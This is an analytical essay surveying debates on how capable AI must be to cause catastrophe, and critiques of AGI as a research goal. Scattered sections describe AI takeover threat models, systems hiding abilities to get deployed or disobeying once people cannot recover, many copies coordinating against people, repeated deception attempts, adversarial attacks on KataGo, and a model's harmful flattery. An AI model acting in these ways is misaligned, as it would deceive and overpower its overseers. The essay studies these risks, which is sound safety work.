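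Some of these examples are stronger evidence against the threshold claim than others. A machine that can out-research the world's scientists lacks few of the abilities that matter, so someone who accepts the claim could say it is effectively AGI. It closely resembles PASTA. The virus is a better example of a narrow danger, but viruses replicate using the machinery of the cells they infect. Software can copy itself only onto computers that people own and power, and a machine that built physical copies of itself would need mines and factories. The dictator's persuasion also depended on a party, a police force and an army to carry out his orders. A dangerous system would probably need several abilities, though far fewer than people have.

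Critch and Krueger chose to look for "minimum viable existential risks", specific sets of abilities that would be enough for disaster, instead of starting from superintelligence. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires excellence in practically every field, which they did not think a dangerous system would need. His arguments that people could not stop a superintelligence also seemed to assume that it would act roughly like a rational agent.

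### How people could fail to notice

A developer might correctly conclude from testing that people could stop a system, but the system could still become unstoppable after release. Critch and Krueger imagine that one group runs a system that automatically develops machine-learning programs but lacks a key cognitive ability. Another group then publishes an algorithm that supplies that ability. The system finds the algorithm, uses it and becomes prepotent, although neither group built a prepotent system or took responsibility for the combination.

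A change in people can also create the danger. If a war destroyed much of our capacity to respond, or if we lost important skills after decades of relying on machines, we might no longer be able to stop a system that had not changed. This is a problem for the threshold claim, because no level of machine ability marks the start of the danger on its own.

Developers might also release a system without realizing that it is already prepotent. Some will not check its abilities. Others may unintentionally select for concealment by discarding every version that shows dangerous abilities, which leaves the harmless versions and any dangerous ones that the tests missed. A system that can plan might also hide its abilities to get released. In all these cases the developers will have designed their precautions for a weaker system, which makes them more likely to have overlooked misalignment too.

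Critch and Krueger called for a rigorous theory of how to recognize prepotence, but nobody has one. Like transformative AI, prepotent AI is defined by its effects, and by the time people could observe them, it would be too late. Developers later adopted capability thresholds, which avoid this problem because they are defined by testable abilities. In 2020, Critch and Krueger thought existing AI could not threaten extinction because its abilities and deployment were too limited.

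### Losing control gradually

A year earlier, in *What failure looks like*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) had described how people might lose control without any single moment of takeover. He began by observing that trial and error works best for goals people can measure quickly. For example, a campaign can experiment to find out what persuades Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether voting for her would help create the kind of society Bob wants.

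Machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful, so it favours goals that are easy to measure. Police forces might reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints, and companies might raise profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. For a while people would notice and choose better measures. Eventually this would become too complicated for them, and they would hand it to AI, which would pursue some easily measured goal of its own. Countries that slowed down would fall behind. Meanwhile, many people would be getting richer, so they might never agree on when things had gone wrong.

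Christiano thought this could end in a sudden breakdown. Training keeps programs that perform well. A program that sought influence would perform well to get deployed, so its results would look the same as those of a program that only aimed to do its job. Such programs might behave well for years, then stop during a war or a serious cyberattack, when people could not recover from so many failures at once. Military leaders might find that their automated forces ignored an order.

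The two halves of this story require very different abilities. Video recommendation software already optimizes for a measurable target with little information about what is good for the viewer. A system that waits for the right moment to disobey would need a detailed understanding of the world and the ability to plan, which would bring it much closer to most definitions of AGI.

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Critch, 2021) describes a scenario in which catastrophe doesn't depend on any AI waiting for the right time to act. Software companies sell assistants that advise managers and then largely replace them, and businesses that don't buy the assistants fall behind. Automated companies in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing begin trading mostly with each other. Within a few years they have retired nearly all their workers on generous terms. Their goods are so cheap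 that nobody can convince a court that the companies are harming consumers. By the time people are sure that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, people rely on the companies for basic needs and cannot shut them down. The companies gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch then retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks automating themselves to keep up. The ending stays the same because competition drives every version. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, who will get there no matter who leads or whether someone briefly wanders off. Correcting or closing one company would achieve little, because the others would carry on.

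Critch argues that every AI could do what its owner wants and the total effect could still be fatal. An obvious objection is that a company whose AI faithfully served its owners would not destroy the air they breathe. In a podcast interview cited in jbkjr's *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, Critch replies that people already do something similar when they pollute. Each driver gets the whole benefit of a journey and bears only a tiny share of the damage. But people do sometimes agree to limit pollution. Critch and Krueger mention the Montreal Protocol, which banned the chemicals that damage the ozone layer only 14 years after scientists discovered the problem. So Critch's scenario requires people to keep failing to agree until they can no longer enforce an agreement.

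Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extended this reasoning from the economy to culture and the state. They argue that these systems serve people fairly well largely because they depend on people's participation. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and most consumers have money to spend because they work. Pay for labour has made up about 60% of US GDP for over a century. If AI does the work, income will no longer go mainly to workers, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits will have little incentive to represent its citizens. When people lose power in one area, it becomes harder for them to defend it in another, since companies that profit from automation can spend the money on influencing the law.

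People might stay rich but lose their influence over what the economy produces. In a worse version, AI systems outbid them for land and energy until they cannot afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a plausible plan to stop this, and that making each AI do what its designers intend would not be enough.

None of this requires a sudden jump in ability or an AI that seeks power, but people lose their bargaining power only when machines can replace them in most kinds of work. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete with people "across nearly all cognitive domains". If AI could do only half of all jobs, the people doing the other half could still strike, pay taxes and choose what to buy. A gradual catastrophe may therefore need AI close to human level.

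The process could begin earlier, though, because firms and students may stop investing in skills that they expect machines to take over, making replacement more likely before the machines are ready. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a classification of AI risks, lists the level of competence for gradual loss of control as "variable". *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. That assumption may be wrong if mass unemployment leads voters to restrict AI while they still can.

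Whether people can still take work back from AI will depend partly on how much they have already handed over. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined people delegating work to 100 billion AI "employees". He said that by then the AIs together would be much more powerful than people and could stop anyone who tried to reverse the change, and that people would have no other way to get the work done.

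### The argument from numbers

Karnofsky made a similar point about open conflict in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes in 2022. He supposes that AIs with roughly human abilities try to disempower humanity, leaving aside why they would. He argues that they could win without being cleverer than people, because there could be so many of them.

His estimate uses Cotra's biological anchors and assumes that developers build the first such AI in about 2036. This AI could do anything a person can do when working remotely from a computer. Training it takes far more computation than running it, so he estimates that the resources used for training could run several hundred million copies for a year. That is over a hundred times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn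 money to rent more hardware and do research to make better use of it.

People could try to switch off the servers, but Karnofsky replied that the AIs might persuade or blackmail people into renting property for them, or exploit security flaws so that a company's servers seemed to be working normally. He also thought that rival companies' and governments' own AIs would not help if the AIs were willing to coordinate with each other against people. The argument depends heavily on that willingness, which he assumes.

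More recent figures are lower. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei expects that by about 2027 the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it. A LessWrong commenter on the essay put the maximum at tens of millions, partly because less hardware will exist if such AI arrives early. But Amodei also expects each copy to work at 10 to 100 times human speed. Three million copies would then do as much thinking as 30 to 300 million people, which is not far from Karnofsky's estimate. The copies would often have to wait for the physical world to respond, however.

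This argument lowers the threshold only from superintelligence to human level, because each copy can already do nearly everything a person can do at a computer. It would extend to weaker systems only if many weak workers could replace fewer strong ones. That is plausible for work that divides into small pieces, such as searching a large program for security flaws, but less so when success depends on one good judgement, such as whether to trust an ally.

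Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, disputed the idea that individual intelligence gives people their power. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. Grace attributed most of the difference to accumulated knowledge and cooperation, and so did not expect a machine slightly cleverer than a person to outdo a whole society. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of the mathematician John von Neumann.

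This is a good argument against takeover by one slightly superhuman machine, but a much weaker one against a hundred million machines, which might form a society of their own. Grace guesses that AI would be better than people at coordinating and at absorbing shared knowledge. Her point about ownership is harder for Karnofsky to answer. People will probably own the AIs, sell their work and keep the money, so the number of AIs could grow enormously without the AIs acquiring property or legal rights. To take over, they would have to steal resources or find people willing to help.

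### When one skill replaces another

The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2021) argued in *Artificial general intelligence and the common sense argument* that "common sense" tends to be a label for whatever people still do better than AI. If so, AI will seem to lack it until it matches us at everything. People who think AI is far from dangerous often point to something it does badly. In 2020, for example, an automatic camera at a football match repeatedly followed a linesman's bald head instead of the ball, and many viewers took this as proof that AI lacked common sense. Häggström thought it more useful to ask which abilities AI would need to take power from people. He thought language was probably more important than chess, since people control much of the world through what they say and write. He welcomed the term "prepotent AI" because it shifted attention to such questions.

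A missing ability matters less if a different ability can do the same job. Häggström's example is Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes through a maze to marked places. Every human player quickly learns that a box pushed into a corner is stuck. A program became superhuman at solving the puzzles, apparently without learning this.

An AI can also make up for a lack of skill by making many attempts. Suppose only one in a hundred of its attempts at deception works. If it makes 300 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, assuming that the attempts are independent and that nobody raises the alarm after the first few. LeCun used similar arithmetic to argue that small errors would make long tasks nearly impossible, but in his calculation a single failure ruins the whole task, whereas here a single success is enough. One success is often enough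 to break into a computer network too, but running a country is more like LeCun's case.

Häggström wrote that nobody had given a clear argument why an AI without common sense could not take over the world. That is a fair reply to people who think a lack of common sense guarantees safety, but it does not show that such a takeover is likely. Unlike an AI attempting a takeover, a Sokoban program can practise as often as its developers like, on puzzles with fixed rules, with nobody trying to stop it.

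In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested how far a weak Go player can get against a strong one. They attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, which had learned by playing against itself. They trained an adversary against fixed copies of KataGo, starting from random moves and facing stronger versions as it improved. The adversary could check how KataGo's neural network would respond to any position, but had no access to the network's internal settings. During games it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

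Their first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues changed KataGo to prevent this and trained another adversary. This one lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured them. How often it won depended on how many positions KataGo examined before each move:

| Positions KataGo examined per move | KataGo's strength | Adversary's win rate |
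|---|---|---|
| None | A top-100 European player | 100% |
| 4,096 | Much stronger than the best people | 95.7% |
| 10 million (without the change) | Far beyond the best people | 72% |

Wang and colleagues report that their adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Training it took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Yet the adversary was so bad at ordinary Go that amateurs could beat it. Human experts learned its strategy and, without a computer's help, used it to beat KataGo and other superhuman programs. Training KataGo to resist the attack did not remove the underlying weakness.

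The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary, so a single scale of ability cannot predict every result even within one game. A system far below human level overall might therefore defeat people or institutions by exploiting one weakness. The experiment is also mildly reassuring, because people beat a superhuman machine once they knew its weakness, and a dangerous AI might have weaknesses too. The adversary also had advantages that an AI attacking a government would lack. It practised against an opponent that never changed, could consult that opponent's network, and suffered no consequences when it lost.

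### Capabilities or intelligence?

Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in 2023 that people discussing catastrophic risk should speak of "capabilities" or "competence" instead of "intelligence". Many people associate intelligence with consciousness or human emotion, but an AI can be dangerous without either. They may also dismiss an impressive result because the machine does not "really" understand what it is doing, though the risk depends on what it can do. And they associate intelligence with mathematics more than politics, though skill at manipulating people may be the greater danger.

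One commenter objected that this leads people to ask why, if deception is a separate capability, developers can't leave it out. Some ways of building capable AI are so open-ended that deception could emerge by accident, and the commenter thought "intelligence" described that situation better. Krakovna agreed that people might wrongly assume capabilities are unrelated, but she thought it fairly easy to explain that a language model which is useful and understands the world will also become better at deceiving people. Another commenter suggested using several terms, including "cognitive ability", which helps to explain why these skills tend to go together. That term also excludes capabilities that don't worry people, such as the strength of a robot's arm.

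The commenters' point affects how general AI might be when it first becomes dangerous. If dangerous abilities develop separately, AI could acquire one of them long before it approaches human level. If they improve together, the first system with a dangerous combination may also be fairly general. Krakovna expected these abilities to be correlated and was writing about the risks of general AI, so she was not arguing against the threshold claim.

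### Misuse and harmful conduct so far

The best-known case involving a narrow system is from 2022. Urbina and colleagues reported in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* that a program for finding medicines had generated 40,000 potentially toxic molecules in less than six hours, including known chemical weapons. The program could do almost nothing else. The researchers made none of the molecules, so the study shows only that a narrow system can produce dangerous information. To cause harm, a person would still have had to manufacture a weapon and use it.

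Broad systems have already done some harm. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* points to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model whose extreme flattery of users may have contributed to several suicides. It also mentions the job market for translators, which AI has upended. These harms did not require AGI, but they fall far short of catastrophe.

Transformer expects the first society-wide risks to come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else. The evidence so far only partly fits this. The molecule program was narrow, but GPT-4o, though well short of AGI, could attempt many tasks.

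### Why the threshold might still be near human level

How capable an AI must be to cause a catastrophe depends on what people contribute. The claim that AI must reach human level to be dangerous is weakest for misuse, because a person supplies the motive, chooses the target and can do almost anything the AI can't. An article in Transformer argues that an expert who wanted to create a new bioweapon would need only a model with powerful biological capabilities, but accepts that loss of control does require AGI.

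An AI acting against people must rely on its own abilities unless it can recruit allies. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2022) considers systems that can make and carry out plans and that outperform the best people at some set of tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, engineering, military or political strategy, and persuasion. These requirements leave out most of what people can do, including nursing and plumbing, but they are still broad and demanding. A takeover would probably involve many steps and meet resistance, so a weakness in any important area could give people a chance to stop it.

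Grace adds that people will have AI tools of their own. An AI that could plan and act independently might have only a small advantage over people using similar tools, at least on large tasks where a short delay does not matter. Even a large advantage in intelligence might not bring control. Elephants are smarter than gnats but do not rule them, and people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. These comparisons are suggestive at best, because elephants have no use for power over gnats, and the differences between people are small compared with those that might exist between an AI and people. But they do show that being better at one thing, even a very useful one, often does not lead to dominance.

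Dangerous abilities may also arrive close together, as Krakovna expected. Developers have found that training one broad model improves many skills at once, and by 2026 the same kind of model could write software, find flaws in software and persuade people. If research, strategy and deception all become dangerous within a short period, AGI may be a reasonable guide to when the risk begins, even though no system needs every human ability to be dangerous. Even then, a government that waited for AI to master the last human skill before preparing might be a year or two late.

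The harm AI has caused so far is far below catastrophe, but this does little to decide between the two views. People who place the threshold at human level expect limited harm until then, but limited harm is also consistent with a lower threshold that AI has not yet reached. In 2020 Garfinkel was uncomfortable that the newer arguments for extinction risk rested on a few blog posts. Longer and more careful work has appeared since, though most of it is still reasoning about systems that do not exist.

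Garfinkel also thought that if progress was gradual, people would probably see smaller failures before any that could destroy the world. Christiano was less confident that such warnings would be enough, because if people are good at fixing small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one, and the next failure they see could be too large to recover from.

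## 2021 to 2026: the case against AGI as a goal

In the early 2020s, two camps that disagreed about when AI becomes dangerous both concluded that nobody should be trying to build AGI. Economists and AI ethics researchers objected to the attempt's effects on workers, science and the distribution of power, and many of them doubted that it would succeed. Safety researchers objected because they thought AGI might actually be built.

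### Replacing people or helping them

Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021) made an early and sweeping case for the first view in *How AI Fails Us*. They criticised what the leading laboratories were funding and building, which they called "actually existing AI", after "actually existing socialism". They deliberately avoided attacking AGI itself because many of them thought the idea too poorly defined to oppose, and they worried that opposing it would make it look like a meaningful goal.

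In their account, the laboratories measured progress by whether a machine could match a person, prized machines that worked without people, and concentrated money and decisions in very few hands. Siddarth and colleagues thought the concentration followed from the rest. If the achievement is a machine that manages alone, it looks more impressive the more resources go into the machine and the fewer people stand around it. Their example is GPT-3. They say Microsoft put $1 billion into its development in a single year through OpenAI, which had a staff of about 150. By their rough reckoning, that was about as much capital per employee as Gosplan, the Soviet state planning agency, directed in 1975. (Gosplan had no competitors, though, and OpenAI soon had several.)

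In their economic argument, Siddarth and colleagues distinguish technology that takes over workers' tasks from technology that creates new tasks for them. In the United States, the two effects largely balanced between 1947 and 1987, and workers' share of national income held steady. Then machines took over tasks faster, new tasks appeared more slowly, and the share fell. Siddarth and colleagues cite an estimate that automation accounts for 50 to 70% of the rise in wage inequality. They acknowledge that this automation did not use the tools people now call AI. The figures therefore show that automation can outpace the creation of new work, but not whether AI will have the same effect.

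In a footnote, they argue that human level is an especially bad target. While a machine is much worse than a person at a job, employers keep the person. Once it is much better, they have already replaced the person, and further improvements make the product cheaper. In between, a small improvement can lead an employer to replace a worker while barely raising output. A research programme that aims for human level at one skill after another will therefore keep working in the range where workers lose most and customers gain least. The argument realistically assumes that people who lose a job cannot immediately find an equally good one.

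A machine must pass through the range of human ability before it becomes much better than people, so Siddarth and colleagues would rather developers chose different tasks. Their preferred example is AlphaFold. Computers were already better than people at predicting the structure of proteins, and the predictions help medical scientists with work that computers cannot do. But AlphaFold also takes over some work that laboratory scientists used to do through slow and expensive experiments, so whether it helps or replaces people depends partly on whose job you consider.

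The economist Erik Brynjolfsson made a related argument in *The Turing Trap* (2022). He is less hostile to human-like AI, which he thinks could raise productivity and help us understand our own minds. But he worries that workers would lose bargaining power, because they can insist on a share of what a business earns only if the business would earn less without them.

Suppose a technician who repairs boilers earns a firm $60 an hour. An AI that helps to find faults raises this to $100, but it is useless without someone to do the repair. The firm now loses $100 an hour if the technician leaves, so the technician can ask for a raise. Now suppose that the firm can buy a robot that does the whole job and also earns $100 an hour. The two machines raise output by the same amount, but with the robot the firm loses nothing when the technician leaves. (Other technicians looking for work would hold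 the wage down in the first case too, though not to zero.)

Brynjolfsson also thinks that imitating people creates less value than giving them new abilities. He imagines that Daedalus, the craftsman of Greek myth, had built machines to do every job in ancient Greece. Nobody would have had to work, but everyone would still have lived with ancient Greek pottery and medicine. Most of the improvement in living standards since then has come from things that nobody at the time could make. This is a good argument against machines that only copy existing jobs, but it is weaker against AGI, because inventing is also a job, and a machine that could invent as Daedalus did might eventually have discovered antibiotics.

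He partly blames taxes for the excess of imitation. The United States taxes wages more heavily than income from capital, which rewards companies for replacing staff. He wants governments to remove such incentives, and says slowing technology down is not the solution.

Neither argument settles whether a machine should be general. The same language model can advise a call-centre worker or answer the calls itself, so much depends on how employers use it. Brynjolfsson concedes that narrow tools fail on unusual cases, which suggests that a tool may need broad knowledge to be very useful. A tool that helps workers can also develop into one that replaces them. In 2021 Siddarth and colleagues counted Copilot, an assistant that suggests code to programmers, as a move away from autonomous AI. By 2026 similar systems were writing whole programs by themselves.

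### Where the goal comes from

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues sorted the value judgements in definitions of AGI into kinds. Some concern money, as in Suleyman and Bhaskar's proposed test, in which an AI must turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Others concern physical tasks. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, suggested that a machine should have to go into an ordinary American home and make coffee, whereas "Levels of AGI" leaves such tasks out. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find this omission mysterious, since physical tasks seem no harder to measure than mental ones. Definitions also differ on whether a machine must think as people do or only match their results.

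Such choices affect what people build. A laboratory would hire roboticists if it adopted the coffee test, but not if it adopted Suleyman's. So setting AGI as a technical target involves a judgement about what is good. That doesn't make it a bad target, since "health" involves such a judgement too, and doctors are right to pursue it. The objection is that laboratories make the judgement for everybody else, often without saying so.

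In a 2024 paper, Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres asked how so many people came to want AGI. They traced the goal to a group of beliefs they call TESCREAL, for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Roughly, believers in the first four look forward to technology transforming human beings and eventually the universe. Rationalism here means a movement that grew up around blogs about clear thinking. Effective altruists look for the most effective ways to do good, and longtermists give great weight to people who may live in the distant future.

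*The TESCREAL Bundle*, from Gebru's research institute DAIR, summarizes the argument. Gebru and Torres say that the values behind much of the AGI effort have roots in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, which tried to improve humanity by controlling who had children. They think racism, ableism and other attitudes from that movement remain widespread among people working towards AGI. As a result, they argue, these people build systems that harm marginalized groups and centralize power, while using the language of safety to evade accountability.

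Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label tells us anything. One difficulty is that it covers both people who want AGI as soon as possible and people who want to ban it. Torres, replying to a version of this point, writes that the effective accelerationists, who want to speed AI up, and the effective altruists have visions of the future that are "more or less identical". But the two groups disagree about whether anybody should build AGI now, which is what the goal claim is about, even if their visions of the distant future may be alike.

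A goal's origins also can't settle whether it is a good one, since people can want a good thing for bad reasons. Companies may not need an ideology to pursue AGI. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* finds a "straightforwardly commercial logic" in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, which defined AGI by profit. It describes consumer language models as brilliant marketing, because firms can point to them as proof that bigger breakthroughs are close.

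Gebru and Torres also make an argument that does not depend on history: engineers cannot properly test an undefined system for safety. They say this in their abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprinted. An engineer testing a lift knows what load it has to carry and can try a heavier one. Nobody can write a specification like that for a system advertised for every task in every environment. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, reports that Gebru and Torres want researchers to build well-defined, limited systems instead.

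Anyone who sells a general-purpose model already faces this problem. But developers can test a general system for particular dangers, and a hospital can test it for a particular job. So the argument is a strong reason to approve such systems one use at a time, and a less direct reason not to build them.

### Six traps

In the spring of 2023 the computer scientist Talia Ringer proposed bringing together a large group of researchers to write a critique of AGI. Blili-Hamelin, who joined the group, described the project to Hendrix (2025) in *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?*. The group had sixteen members when it published *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* in 2025 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. The paper describes six traps that make it harder for researchers to choose good goals, and argues that talk of AGI makes each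 one worse.

They call the first trap the *illusion of consensus*. People use the same word and assume they mean the same thing by it, so they never discuss what they want. In January 2025 Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment company SoftBank, told Donald Trump at the White House to expect AGI within his term. Margaret Mitchell, one of the sixteen (not to be confused with Melanie Mitchell), told Hendrix that she wonders what listeners thought Son was talking about. Research on fairness in AI shows a way out. Researchers in that field now widely accept that "fair" has several conflicting mathematical definitions, so they know they have to choose.

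*Supercharging bad science* happens when a goal is so vague that almost any result can count as progress towards it. For instance, one team took a model's ability to connect objects with their visual surroundings as evidence of "imagination", without checking whether it had much to do with human imagination. Vague goals also make it easy to find a pattern in data and then present it as a prediction that came true. Eryk Salvaggio, another of the sixteen, told Hendrix about Diana Forsythe, an anthropologist who studied AI developers in the 1990s and found that their main question was "Does it work?" A scientist should also ask whether it works for the expected reason.

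The third trap, *presuming value-neutrality*, is to treat a choice about what matters as purely technical. One of the paper's examples is Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, whose formula gives more weight to simpler environments, so a simple puzzle counts for far more than caring for a sick child. That weighting may be sensible for studying learning in general, but it becomes a judgement about what matters when people use the score to decide which machines are better or what researchers should build next.

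In a *goal lottery*, a goal is adopted because of luck or incentives rather than merit. For decades, researchers neglected deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, while the AI industry invested in expert systems, which follow hand-written rules. Deep learning revived in the 2010s partly because chips suited to parallel calculation happened to be available. Benchmarks can also become goals this way, because the top score on a popular test brings prestige and funding even if it is a poor measure of how useful a system is. The paper is sceptical even of Chollet's ARC puzzles, which he designed to measure efficient learning, arguing that they have become another leaderboard to climb.

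*Generality debt* takes its name from technical debt, the extra work that programmers create for themselves later by taking shortcuts. Here the shortcut is to put off deciding what a system is for because it can supposedly do anything. The paper lists eight things that machine-learning researchers have meant by "general", including doing many kinds of task, accepting many kinds of data, and coping with problems unlike those in training. Many researchers rely on the idea without saying which meaning they intend. Tests billed as measures of a model's overall ability are often bundles of separate tests, which may not cover the abilities that its users need.

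Finally, *normalized exclusion* means the people who choose the goals leave out those who will live with the results. In 2015 image-recognition software labelled Black people as gorillas, and according to the paper, companies had still not solved the problem more than eight years later. The exclusion extends to other disciplines and to researchers who cannot afford large computers. Talk of AGI adds to it because someone who expects a machine to replace experts in every field may see little reason to consult them.

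Most of these are recognizable faults in AI research, but it is less certain how much AGI has to do with them. Blili-Hamelin told Hendrix that every problem in the discussion of bad science exists without AGI, and that the vague language makes them much worse. The paper supports this mostly with examples and reasoning. A comparison would be more convincing, such as checking whether papers that mention AGI define their terms less often than similar papers that don't.

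The sixteen make three recommendations. Researchers should state highly specific goals. The field should pursue many goals by many methods, and could spread its computing power among them instead of using most of it to pursue AGI. More people should help choose the goals, including users, experts in other fields, the workers who label data and anyone the research affects. As an example of a different goal, Mitchell told Hendrix about her earlier job at a company that made assistive technology, where the aim was to help people and did not involve AGI.

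If the field insists on one overall goal, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings". This is at least as vague as AGI, and people could easily think they agree on it when they don't. They reply that there are established ways to find out whether a technology meets people's needs, and that democratic debate can deal with disagreements about what people need. Both replies are reasonable, but by the same reasoning, a vague goal like AGI could be useful if people attached specific tests to it, which is roughly what some defenders of AGI want to do.

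### What researchers said in the AAAI survey

In March 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a report on the future of AI research. It included a survey of 475 people, about two thirds of them in academia and just over half in North America. The panel reported that 77% gave priority to designing AI with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile", while 23% preferred "the direct pursuit of AGI".

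This gives critics of AGI some support, but the question's wording makes the result hard to interpret. Hardly anyone favours an unacceptable balance of risks and benefits, and someone building AGI could argue that AGI will have an acceptable one. "Direct pursuit" also leaves out people who expect AGI to emerge from work on useful products. Opposition was limited too, as 70% rejected halting AGI research until such systems can be fully controlled. The respondents were mostly academics, so the survey is weak evidence of what people in the leading laboratories want.

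### Leaving out an ingredient

Safety researchers who oppose AGI usually mean a more specific kind of machine than the ICML paper does, because they need to say what nobody should build. Aguirre opposes combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one machine. He argues that this combination is what makes people so effective, and that machines with it could replace them wholesale. A machine that lacks any of the three still depends on people for something. A self-driving car can act alone but can only drive, and a chatbot with broad, deep knowledge still needs someone to tell it what to do.

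Aguirre would enforce the limit in four ways. Companies would have to measure and report the computation they use. Governments would cap it, partly through security features built into AI chips. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would be liable for any harm, even if they had not been careless. Those who built more limited systems would get some protection from lawsuits. Regulation would become stricter as the risk increased, and the most capable systems would need guarantees of safety and control before anyone developed them. Aguirre thinks enforcement is feasible because only a handful of companies make the specialized chips.

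He proposes "Tool AI" in place of AGI. The chapter *What are AGI and superintelligence?* in his essay Keep the Future Human describes it as a combination of narrow AI, general-purpose AI at about the level of an average person, and guaranteed control. He therefore does not object to generality as such, and would allow coding assistants, research tools and competent agents with a narrow job. He expects tools like these to transform medicine and speed up science. According to the essay, the limits would leave room for "an enormous AI and AI hardware industry", and humanity could decide to go further later, after a global discussion and with strong guarantees of safety.

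A weakness of the plan is that autonomy is easy to add to a general and highly intelligent model, so a system with those two properties may need only an afternoon's work to gain the third. This is a reason to cap computation as well as restrict how people use a model. But a fixed cap gets weaker as methods improve. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, about the rate Alexander reported, after three years a company could stay under the cap and train a model that would have needed 27 times as much computation at the start.

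In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (February 2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues instead propose keeping generality and intelligence but leaving out agency. Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world without trying to change it. It would combine a world model that produces theories to explain the data with a program that uses those theories to answer questions. Neither part would imitate people or try to please them.

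The system would also keep track of how uncertain it was. In outline, it would calculate the probability of an answer by considering every plausible theory and giving each one weight according to how well the data support it:

P(answer | data) = Σ P(answer | theory) × P(theory | data)

Suppose that, given the data, one theory of how a drug works has a 70% probability and implies a 10% chance of liver damage, while a rival theory has a 30% probability and implies a 60% chance. The overall chance of liver damage is then 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 25%. A system that used only the more likely theory would estimate 10% and be overconfident.

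Bengio and colleagues suggest using such a system for research, including on AI safety, and as a guard on other AIs. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and block it if the figure was too high. It might eventually help people work out whether they can build superintelligent agents safely.

The old dispute about tools and agents applies here too. Someone could ask the Scientist AI which action is most likely to make them rich, take that action and ask again, and the person and machine together would act as a capable agent. Bengio's design might prevent a machine from having dangerous aims of its own, but the people using it could still have such aims. Companies that want work done will also still prefer a system that does the work itself.

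In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the much shorter *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The fears listed in the statement range from people becoming economically obsolete to human extinction. Bengio signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, and figures from both ends of the American political spectrum.

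| Proposal | What it would rule out | What it would still permit |
|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | Highly autonomous, general and intelligent systems, and any computation above the caps | Narrow systems, general assistants under human control, and possibly AGI much later |
| Bengio and colleagues | Nothing by law, since it is a research plan | General and even superhuman systems that explain and predict but do not act |
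| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Superintelligence, until its two conditions hold | Everything short of superintelligence, including human-level AGI |

These limits are quite different, although many of the same people support them. The statement would permit a human-level agent that Aguirre would forbid. It defines superintelligence by performance on nearly all cognitive tasks and doesn't mention agency, so it might also forbid a sufficiently capable Scientist AI, which Bengio hopes will be the safe alternative. The conflict is limited because the prohibition would end if scientists agreed that the system was safe and the public wanted it.

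### Replies to the critics

One reply to the ICML paper is that a vague goal can still give people a direction. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, made this point in June 2026 with a comparison to driving. To take an invented case, a family in Venice who want to spend a week in the mountains can drive north before choosing a village, and arguing about the exact meaning of "mountains" would only delay them.

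This is persuasive as an account of the past few years. Researchers never agreed on what AGI was, but they could tell that language models were becoming broader and better, and progress on one test usually came with progress on others. Treating AGI as a direction works less well as it gets closer, because its definitions require different things. A company that will stop when it has earned $100 billion and one that wants a machine able to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen may start with the same work, but their work will eventually diverge. A direction also doesn't show when to slow down, which is the main thing safety researchers want to know.

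A second reply is that general systems may be the cheapest way to get many specific benefits. In the earlier example of a company that wants AI for a thousand tasks, building one broad model and adapting it saved $4 billion compared with building a thousand separate systems. A company that cared only about those tasks would still build the broad model. Pursuing many specific goals might therefore lead to much the same system as pursuing AGI.

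Generality debt is a partial answer to this, because the $4 billion saving may disappear when the company has to check that the model is safe and reliable at each task. Over a thousand tasks, the saving is $4 million per task, so the specialized systems are cheaper if testing the broad model costs over $4 million more per task than testing a specialized system. The extra testing surely won't cost that much for a tool that tidies up meeting notes, but it might for one that controls a power station. AlphaFold also shows that a specialized system can bring a large benefit without anyone building a general one first.

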